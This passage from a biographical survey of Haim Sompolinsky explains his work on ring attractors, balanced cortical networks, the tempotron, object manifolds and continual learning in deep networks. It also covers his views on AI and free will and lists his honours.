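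They also objected to the measurement. A moving grating activates the same thalamic neurons at every orientation, and only the order of their firing changes, so the input should include a steady part with no orientation tuning. The experiment measured only the part of the voltage that rose and fell as the bars went by, which made the thalamic input look more selective than it was.

Sompolinsky and Shapley admitted that the ring model did not fit all the data either. In the warm, working cortex, the voltage signal was two to five times larger than the thalamic contribution but just as broadly tuned. The cortex seemed to amplify the signal without sharpening it, whereas the ring model predicts that it does both.

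In 2007 Ian Finn, Nicholas Priebe and Ferster answered the argument from contrast by reporting that a cell's voltage varies more from trial to trial when contrast is low. A weak stimulus away from the preferred orientation therefore still sometimes brings the cell to threshold, and the width of the tuning can stay constant without a cortical ring.

Current models combine the two explanations. *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* (2024) calls the old division into feed-forward and recurrent models "highly oversimplified". In its model, the thalamus supplies only about a tenth of the synaptic input to the cortex's input layer, yet the wiring within that layer follows a scheme usually associated with Hubel and Wiesel's feed-forward explanation. Rózsa, Cagnol and Antolík (2026), in *Iso-orientation bias of layer 2/3 connections*, also start with oriented thalamic input.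 They add long-range connections in the layers above, with a moderate bias towards linking neurons that prefer the same orientation. When they remove this bias, the model's spontaneous activity largely stops resembling the cortex's orientation map.

Direct tests have only partly supported the wiring rule. *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* (2024) reports experiments that used light to activate small groups of neurons without a visual stimulus. When the neurons in a group shared a preference, compact groups mostly suppressed the cells around them, while more spread-out groups amplified activity, but only in nearby cells. The 1995 claim that sharp tuning originates almost entirely in the cortex is therefore less well supported than it was, although cortical connections clearly amplify and shape the response.

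### The compass of the fly

The best evidence for a ring attractor came from the neurons that track the direction in which an animal is heading, a circuit Sompolinsky had not been modelling. Many animals have such neurons, and in the mid-1990s other theorists proposed ring circuits for this sense of direction in rats. In fruit flies, the compass neurons form a physical ring in a structure called the ellipsoid body, and adjacent neurons respond most strongly to adjacent headings, as *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* (2024) describes.

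Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman, at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, imaged these neurons in 2015. They held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a floating ball, whose movements turned a visual scene around it. A fluorescent protein made active neurons glow, revealing a single bump of activity that moved around the ring as the fly turned. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024), the bump stays in place when the fly stops and follows its turns even in darkness. The neurons therefore hold a heading without a visual cue, which a circuit that only relays visual input could not do.

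In 2017 Sung Soo Kim, Jayaraman and colleagues used light to activate compass neurons at a chosen place on the ring. A new bump formed there and the old one disappeared, as one would expect if distant neurons inhibit each other. *In silico Interrogation of Insect Central Complex Suggests Computational Roles* (2017) notes that the bump sometimes jumps instead of sliding. These jumps need not count against an attractor, because the bump in the 1995 model rotates smoothly only when the directional input is weak. A strong input can build a new bump before the old one has moved.

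Researchers then traced the synapses among the compass neurons with electron microscopy and found local excitation and inhibition directed mainly at neurons on the far side of the ring. Sompolinsky writes in his essay that the connections have the shape the ring model predicted. The fly also has a second set of neurons, missing from the 1995 model, that are active during turns and push the bump round in the direction of the turn. The fly manages with a few dozen compass neurons, whereas the theory assumes a very large number.

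The head direction circuit has evolved differently in different insects. In *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020) simulated the fly's circuit and the locust's and found that both could work as ring attractors. The fly's circuit responded faster to turns because of its pattern of inhibition, while extra connections made the locust's circuit more tolerant of noise.

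The evidence is less complete in mammals. Activity in the rodent heading system moves along a ring-shaped set of states, but nobody has yet measured the connections among the neurons. The same idea extends to two angles, which turns the ring into the surface of a doughnut. Theorists proposed such a circuit for grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Recordings have since shown that grid-cell activity stays on a doughnut-shaped surface, even in the dark and during sleep.

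### Large currents that cancel

The ring model describes a neuron's activity as a smooth rate, but real cortical neurons fire at irregular, almost random times. It was not obvious how they could, because a neuron that adds up many independent inputs should average out their noise.

A neuron with K = 1,000 excitatory inputs, each firing at random ten times a second, receives an average of 200 spikes in 20 milliseconds, which is roughly the time over which it adds up its input. The standard deviation is √200, or about 14. If 200 spikes are just enough to reach threshold, the fluctuations are only 7 per cent of the threshold, and the neuron fires at nearly regular intervals.

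As a postdoc in Jerusalem, Carl van Vreeswijk worked with Sompolinsky on a network with much stronger synapses. They reported the main results in *Chaos in neuronal networks with balanced excitatory and inhibitory activity* (1996) and the full theory in *Chaotic Balanced State in a Model of Cortical Circuits* (1998). Each synapse has a strength of about 1/√K of the threshold. For K = 1,000 this is 0.032, so about 32 excitatory spikes arriving together can make the neuron fire.

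The 200 spikes now add up to 6.3 times the threshold, which on its own would drive the neuron at its maximum rate. Suppose inhibitory inputs of the same strength contribute −5.8. The average net input is then about 0.5, below threshold. The two sets of fluctuations do not cancel, because they are independent, and together they have a standard deviation of about 0.6. The neuron fires when a chance excess of excitation carries it over the threshold, so it fires at irregular times. This state, in which strong excitatory and inhibitory inputs nearly cancel and fluctuations trigger the firing, is called excitation-inhibition balance. With K = 4,000, the two opposing inputs would be twice as large but the fluctuations would be the same size.

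A cancellation this close looks as if it would need careful adjustment. Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky showed that the network finds it without any. Let r_E and r_I be the average rates of the excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and r_X the rate of the neurons that drive the circuit from outside. The input to each population is √K times a weighted sum of these rates, so it stays near threshold only if the sum almost vanishes. With one possible set of weights, this requires

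r_E − 2r_I + r_X = 0 for the excitatory neurons, and

r_E − 1.8r_I + 0.8r_X = 0 for the inhibitory ones.

The solution is r_E = r_I = r_X. Other weights give different ratios between the rates, and a wide range of weights gives a stable state with positive rates. The circuit corrects departures from this state. A 10 per cent excess of excitation raises the input to every neuron by about 0.6 of the threshold. The inhibitory neurons then fire more, which soon removes the excess.

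This strong feedback also makes the network's average activity proportional to its external input, although each neuron responds in an all-or-nothing way. It lets the network follow changes in the input much faster than a single neuron could, partly because many of its neurons are always close to threshold.

The firing stays irregular even with constant external input and no source of noise. The connections are random and sparse, so two neurons share few inputs and fire almost independently. The network is chaotic, like the random networks of 1988, but in this model of two-state neurons, nearly identical copies of the network diverge faster than exponentially. Researchers still dispute how far real neurons share this extreme sensitivity.

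### How close is the balance?

Experimenters have often found that excitation and inhibition rise and fall together in the cortex, but this does not show that the two nearly cancel. Ahmadian and Miller (2019), in *What is the dynamical regime of cerebral cortex?*, argue that they do not nearly cancel in sensory cortex. They call a balance tight if the net input is very small compared with the excitation, and loose if it is between about a tenth of the excitation and all of it. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the net input was about 8 per cent of the excitation, already near the tight side, and this fraction shrinks as 1/√K.

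Their most direct evidence is the size of the currents. A cortical neuron's threshold is typically some 20 millivolts above its resting voltage, so excitation of 6.3 thresholds alone would raise the voltage by about 126 millivolts. Excitatory currents measured in mice would raise it by only 12 to 30 millivolts. In cats, silencing the cortex left a response to the thalamus alone that was a third to a half the size of the normal response. Tight balance requires this external input to be far larger than the net input, because inhibition from the circuit has to cancel it.

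The original problem is also less severe if inputs fire slowly. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs that each fire one spike per second, its average excitatory input is 4.5 times the standard deviation, compared with 14 times at ten spikes per second. Both figures are comparable to ratios recorded in living animals, so close cancellation is not needed to explain those ratios.

The linear response causes another difficulty. Two visual stimuli shown together usually evoke less activity than the sum of their separate effects, but a tightly balanced population would produce the full sum. Ahmadian and Miller obtain the smaller combined response from a loosely balanced network whose neurons respond more and more steeply as their input grows. Inhibition still restrains excitation automatically, but the opposing currents are moderate.

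Ahmadian and Miller acknowledge that their case is weaker for frontal cortex, where neurons have more synapses, and that synapses that weaken with use can make even a tightly balanced network nonlinear. Their objection is persuasive for sensory cortex, but it concerns the size of the cancelling currents. It does not undermine the discovery that a network can balance itself without fine adjustment, which they describe as "seminal".

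The balanced state can also help explain orientation tuning. Balance cancels the average input to a population but not the differences between neurons that average to zero. It can therefore remove the untuned part of a broad thalamic input and keep its weak orientation preference. Van Vreeswijk and David Hansel used this in 2012 to explain how neurons could be sharply tuned in animals whose visual cortex has no orderly map of orientations. Combining balance with an attractor is harder, because balance makes a network react quickly while an attractor requires it to hold its state. Sompolinsky describes this as a subject of current research.

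### The tempotron and the Jerusalem group

In the balanced state, chaos determines the exact time of a spike. Robert Gütig, another postdoc, and Sompolinsky studied the opposite case, in which spike times carry information that a neuron can learn to use. Their 2006 model neuron, the tempotron, has to fire at least once in response to some patterns of input spikes and stay silent for others. Each input spike produces a brief pulse of voltage, scaled by the strength of its synapse. After an error, the learning rule finds the moment when the voltage was highest and changes each synapse in proportion to the size of its pulse at that moment. It strengthens the synapses if the neuron should have fired and weakens them if it should have stayed silent. In simulations the tempotron learned about three random patterns per synapse, compared with a limit of two for the perceptron. The rule requires each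 synapse to have some signal of the error and of when the voltage peaked, and it is uncertain how closely real synapses could approximate this.

Sompolinsky directed the Interdisciplinary Center from 2008 to 2010, while the Hebrew University of Jerusalem was establishing the center's successor, the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences. The Safra Center dates from 2009, and the university still lists him there.

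Several of the people he trained now run their own laboratories. Gütig went to the Max Planck Institute of Experimental Medicine in Göttingen and later to the Charité hospital in Berlin, and in 2016 he extended the tempotron to neurons that must fire a given number of spikes. Van Vreeswijk moved to Paris, where he continued to work on balanced networks, and has since died. Yonatan Loewenstein, a former doctoral student, returned to the Hebrew University as a professor and studies learning and decision-making.

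Two other doctoral students became professors at Ben-Gurion University in Beersheba. Oren Shriki, who had worked with Sompolinsky and Hansel on deriving simple rate equations from realistic neuron models, turned to analysing human brain activity. Maoz Shamir had studied how accurately a population of neurons can represent an angle. If neurons with similar preferences share noise, adding more of them eventually stops improving accuracy. He and Sompolinsky showed in 2006 that variety among the neurons' responses can remove this limit.

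Sebastian Seung, Sompolinsky's co-author on learning from examples, had come to Jerusalem as a postdoc around 1990. He then joined Bell Laboratories and later became a professor at MIT and Princeton, where he moved from theory to studying how neurons are wired together. He co-led the FlyWire project, which in 2024 published a map of the connections in an entire adult fruit fly brain, including those of its compass neurons.

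## Harvard, deep networks and public views, 2006 to 2026

In 2006 Sompolinsky returned to Harvard, where he had been Halperin's postdoc, as a visiting professor at the Center for Brain Science and director of the Swartz Program in Theoretical Neuroscience. He joined the faculty in 2022, according to *Haim Sompolinsky wins top physics prize* (Pattison, 2026). He is now professor of molecular and cellular biology and of physics (in residence), and professor emeritus in Jerusalem. He still directs the Swartz Program and is associate faculty at Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence. Many profiles are out of date. Even ICTP called him a visiting professor at Harvard when it announced his Dirac Medal in 2026.

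Much of his research in these years concerns deep networks, which are artificial neural networks with many layers, trained on examples. He developed the theory of object manifolds with SueYeon Chung, a doctoral student in applied physics at Harvard, and Daniel Lee, then at the University of Pennsylvania and later at Cornell Tech. Qianyi Li and Haozhe Shan, graduate students in biophysics and neuroscience, worked with him on how deep networks learn. The Swartz Foundation's *Harvard University* also lists papers he wrote with Madhu Advani, Andrew Saxe, Julia Steinberg and Naoki Hiratani.

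### How many objects can a population separate?

A memory in the Hopfield model is a single pattern of activity, but an object an animal sees can produce many patterns. A dog seen from the front evokes a different response than the same dog from the side, even in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. An object manifold is the set of all responses of a neural population to one object seen in different positions, sizes and lighting. For N neurons, each response is a point in N-dimensional space, and the manifold is a cloud or surface of these points.

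In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) asked how many objects a perceptron can classify with input from these N neurons. Each of P objects is randomly labeled yes or no, and the perceptron must give the correct label for every view of every object. In a large population, weights that achieve this almost certainly exist if P/N is below a critical value, α_c, and almost certainly do not exist if it is above.

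Two extreme cases set the limits. If all views of an object evoked the same response, each manifold would be a point, and α_c would be 2, the usual limit for a perceptron. If each manifold extended without end in D directions, the perceptron's output could not depend on any of those directions for any of the P objects. That would leave N − PD of the N dimensions for separating the objects. Hence P = 2(N − PD), or α_c = 2/(1 + 2D). A population of 1,000 neurons could separate 2,000 points, but only about 49 objects whose manifolds extend without end in 20 dimensions.

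Real manifolds lie in between. To calculate their capacity, Chung and her co-authors used mean-field theory, following one manifold and replacing the influence of all the others with a random Gaussian vector. The best boundary between the two classes is as far as possible from the nearest responses. It depends on at most one point from each manifold, called the anchor point, which lies in the manifold or between points of it. The anchor point moves if the other objects or their assigned answers change, so each manifold has a distribution of anchor points. The manifold's radius R measures how widely these points spread, relative to the distance between manifold centres, and its dimension D measures how many directions they spread in.

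For manifolds of many dimensions, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give the approximation

α_c = (1 + 1/R²)/D.

Different views of an object move the perceptron's total input up and down by an amount proportional to R√D. To keep every view on the correct side of the boundary, the centre of the manifold must clear it by that margin. The number of points a perceptron can separate with a large margin is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, which gives the term 1/(R²D). The remaining term, 1/D, arises because the boundary can also turn to run alongside a manifold, so even very large manifolds do not reduce the capacity to zero.

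Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, measured these quantities in deep networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. In a network called AlexNet, the dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last layer before the output. The radius fell from above 1.4 in the pixels to 0.8. Put into the formula, these values give about 19 objects per 1,000 neurons at the start and about 130 at the end. (The formula assumes that the manifolds have unrelated positions. Real ones do not, and Cohen and colleagues extended the theory to allow for this.)

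Training produced most of the change. In an untrained network with the same architecture, capacity hardly rose from layer to layer. When Cohen and colleagues shuffled the photographs among the object classes, the improvement disappeared in the trained network too. In the pixels, the true classes were no easier to separate than the shuffled ones, but in the last layers their capacity was about ten times higher. Most of the gain in capacity came near the end of the network, and the dimension rose in the intermediate layers before it fell.

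### Visual cortex and learning from a few examples

In his 2024 essay, Sompolinsky writes that visual cortex and deep networks have "very similar manifold geometries". Li and colleagues published a less clear-cut comparison the same year. They used recordings from the visual cortex of primates to study how well a readout neuron could learn a new category from a few examples. The readout averages the examples of each category into a prototype and assigns a new image to the closer prototype. Accuracy improved along the visual pathway, as it did through the layers of a deep network. The geometry of the manifolds predicted the errors well in both the inferior temporal cortex and the network.

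The dimension of the manifolds, however, changed differently in the two systems. It increased greatly in the early layers of the network and decreased in the later ones. In the primate it stayed low, though it rose between the intermediate area V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. The two systems therefore reach similarly useful representations in different ways, and "very similar" overstates the match.

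A population can separate more objects if their manifolds have few dimensions, but it learns a new object from a few examples more easily if they have many. A prototype based on one example is off-centre in a random direction, and in a space of many dimensions the next image is unlikely to deviate in the same direction. For two equally large manifolds whose centres are one radius apart, and which vary little along the line between those centres, the theory predicts an error rate after one example of about 13 per cent with 5 dimensions and about 1 per cent with 20.

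### When a new task erases an old one

In these experiments only the readout learned. If the deep network itself keeps learning, it can forget an old task after learning a single new one, whereas a Hopfield network loses its memories when it stores too many. In *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026) worked out when deep networks forget in this way.

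Their network learns a sequence of tasks, each from P examples, and cannot go back to examples from earlier tasks. As in Sompolinsky's 1990 work with Tishby and Seung, the energy grows with the network's errors. Here it also includes a penalty on large weights and another, of strength λ, on changes to the weights since the previous task. When λ is very large, the network makes the smallest change to its weights that fits the new examples.

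Suppose first that all tasks share one output. In a very wide network the hidden layers hardly change, so a simplified theory can treat learning as a change in the output weights alone. Each task then has a rule vector, the set of output weights that the network would acquire if it learned that task by itself. Two order parameters compare the tasks. The relevant-feature similarity, γ_RF, measures how far the rule vectors lie along features that the examples of both tasks share. The rule similarity, γ_rule, measures how well the two vectors agree along those shared features. After the network learns the second task, its error on the first is

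F = 2(γ_RF − γ_rule),

where 0 means perfect retention and 1 is the error of a network that answers zero to everything.

The formula follows from the way the network economises on change. It alters its output weights only along the features of the second task, where it replaces the old rule with the new one. This harms the first task only if its examples contain the same features and the rules differ. For instance:

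- If γ_RF is 0.5 and γ_rule is 0.48, the tasks use the same features in nearly the same way, and F is 0.04.
- If γ_RF is 0.5 and γ_rule is 0, they use the same features for unrelated rules, and F is 1.
- If γ_RF is 0.02 and γ_rule is 0, they have almost no relevant features in common, and F is again 0.04.

Learning a new task therefore erases an old one when both depend on the same features but require different answers, while shared inputs alone do not cause forgetting. Shan and colleagues tested this with photographs, some of which had answers attached while others were distractors. They varied how many photographs the tasks shared and how many answers were reversed. Forgetting matched the formula and did not depend on the overall overlap of the inputs.

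Over a long sequence of tasks, forgetting levels off quickly if the tasks are similar and builds up slowly if they are dissimilar. Adding layers makes the relevant features of different tasks less alike, which reduces the forgetting caused by one new task. But forgetting then accumulates over more tasks, so the long-term benefit is smaller.

The outcome changes if each task has its own output and only the hidden layers are shared. What matters then is the load α = P/N, the number of examples per task divided by the number of neurons in a hidden layer. With a very strong penalty on change, there are three regimes:

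- Below α = 1, the network can learn the second task through its new output alone. The hidden layer stays as it was, and the network forgets nothing.
- Between 1 and a critical load α_c, the hidden layer has to change, but only in ways that do not affect the old output. The network remembers the first task perfectly and fits every example of the second, yet fails completely on new inputs for the second task.
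- Above α_c, the network partly forgets the first task and generalises on the second.

The critical load is α_c = 1/γ_sim², where γ_sim measures the overall similarity of the tasks and equals 1 for identical tasks and is close to 0 for unrelated ones. Shan and colleagues tested the prediction on images of handwritten digits, making a second task by rearranging some of the pixels. With 5 per cent rearranged, γ_sim was 0.81 and α_c about 1.5. With 15 per cent, γ_sim was 0.56 and α_c about 3.2. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons and 2,000 examples per task has a load of 2. It would learn the 5 per cent variant at some cost to the original task, but it could not generalise at all on the 15 per cent variant.

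This failure to learn results partly from the extreme penalty. With a moderate λ, the network performed both tasks about as well as if it had learned each alone. The formula for α_c is derived for only two tasks and one hidden layer, but simulations with longer sequences of tasks and with ordinary training showed the same kinds of transition. For neuroscience, the most useful idea may be that activity in the hidden layer can change without harming an old skill if the old output is insensitive to the change. Recordings show that the neural activity underlying a learned task drifts over time, and later learning in the same circuit could be one reason.

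### Views on artificial intelligence

Sompolinsky discussed language models with Shaked in *God is the way of nature*, a 2024 interview that followed the announcement of his Brain Prize. Some people call these systems "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without understanding them, while others see in them the beginnings of general intelligence. He placed himself "somewhere in the middle". A machine that calculates the probability of the next word seemed "completely stupid" to him, but he then wondered whether his own brain was doing the same.

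He preferred to set the philosophical question aside and compare mistakes. He said brains and machines both make them, but in different patterns. For example, he said an AI system would get confused if asked for the fourth word in a sentence. Later systems routinely answer such questions, but his criterion does not depend on that example, since a system can make far fewer mistakes than a person and still make different ones.

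When asked whether AI could become dangerous, Sompolinsky did not answer directly. He called AI a very imperfect model of the human brain and said a better understanding of the brain could improve it. He said the problem lay in existing systems, not the basic approach. When asked whether AI would be fully human in ten years, he replied "I have no doubt about that", then added that it might not resemble humans completely. He takes no position on AI regulation or alignment in this interview or in his essay of the same year.

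He also told Shaked that current AI systems are based partly on the models he had described. In his essay he makes the more defensible claim that deep networks and the models of computational neuroscience share the same principles, since both use many simple connected units that learn from experience. By 2026 he described the relation as mutual, telling Pattison that biological and artificial networks "can each help us understand the other".

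### Free will and punishment

Sompolinsky regards the mind as an emergent property of the brain, produced by its physics, chemistry and biology. He told Shaked in 2024 that people therefore have no free will, and that every decision is nature "doing its thing". He is an observant Jew, but he rejects the idea that a higher power directs human actions. On his view, what a person will do may still be unpredictable, just as the chaotic networks he studied in 1988 obey fixed equations but are unpredictable in practice.

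He accepts that, on this view, nobody deserves punishment any more than a tsunami does. He still defends law and punishment because they protect society and influence future behavior. A person whose decisions have physical causes can still reason about consequences, and the prospect of punishment is one of those causes.

The physicist and rabbi Michael Abraham, who had studied physics with Sompolinsky, later attended his course on neuroscience and free choice at the Hebrew University and wrote a book opposing his position, *The Science of Freedom*. In the 2024 online exchange *Professor Haim Sompolinsky's Position*, Abraham objects that Sompolinsky presents a philosophical conclusion as a scientific one. He argues that people experience choice directly, just as they see trees, and that this is reason enough to believe in it. He also argues that conservation laws describe what happens within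 the laws of nature, so they cannot show that a will never intervenes from outside.

Abraham and Sompolinsky disagree less about punishment. In *Free Choice and Reward and Punishment*, Abraham concedes that a person without free choice could still calculate what to do, and that punishment could affect the calculation. But he compares such punishment to lighting a fire where one does not want people to walk, which deters them without passing judgement. Sompolinsky has already accepted this by giving up the idea of desert.

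The main dispute is whether anything non-physical can move a neuron. Abraham is right that physics cannot rule this out in principle. But a non-physical will that acted on the brain would make neurons behave differently from how physical laws predict, and no experiment has found this. The experience of choosing does not settle the matter either, because a brain that weighs its options by purely physical means might have the same experience. Many philosophers would call that weighing free will, so part of the disagreement may be about what "free will" means.

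Sompolinsky had not changed his mind about free will by August 2026, when the Israeli newspaper Globes interviewed him after he won the Dirac Medal. In the headline of *הפיזיקאי שהפך לחוקר מוח מוביל טוען* (Weinreb, 2026), he claims that there is no such thing as free will. In the interview he also presents morality and values as part of human physics. He recalls that when he moved into biology, nobody understood what physicists were doing there.

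### Honours

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Sompolinsky in 2008, and he won Israel's Landau Prize the same year. He received the Swartz Prize for Theoretical and Computational Neuroscience in 2011, the Mathematical Neuroscience Prize in 2013 and Israel's EMET Prize, for brain research, in 2016.

In 2022 he shared the Gruber Neuroscience Prize with Larry Abbott, Emery Brown and Terrence Sejnowski for their contributions to computational and theoretical neuroscience. Two years later he shared the Brain Prize, worth 1.3 million euros, with Abbott and Sejnowski, and became the first Israeli to win it. The Times of Israel quoted Richard Morris, who chaired the selection committee, as saying that Sompolinsky's work had been "instrumental" in making the field a cornerstone of brain research.

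The Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities elected Sompolinsky in 2026. That August he shared the Dirac Medal with Bernard Derrida, Deepak Dhar and Marc Mézard, for work in statistical mechanics and its extension to fields including theoretical neuroscience and artificial intelligence. Derrida had also worked on neural networks in the 1980s, when he, Elizabeth Gardner and others solved a version of the Hopfield model with asymmetric synapses. The ICTP committee cited work from every stage of Sompolinsky's career, from the spin-glass dynamics with Zippelius to the capacity of object manifolds.
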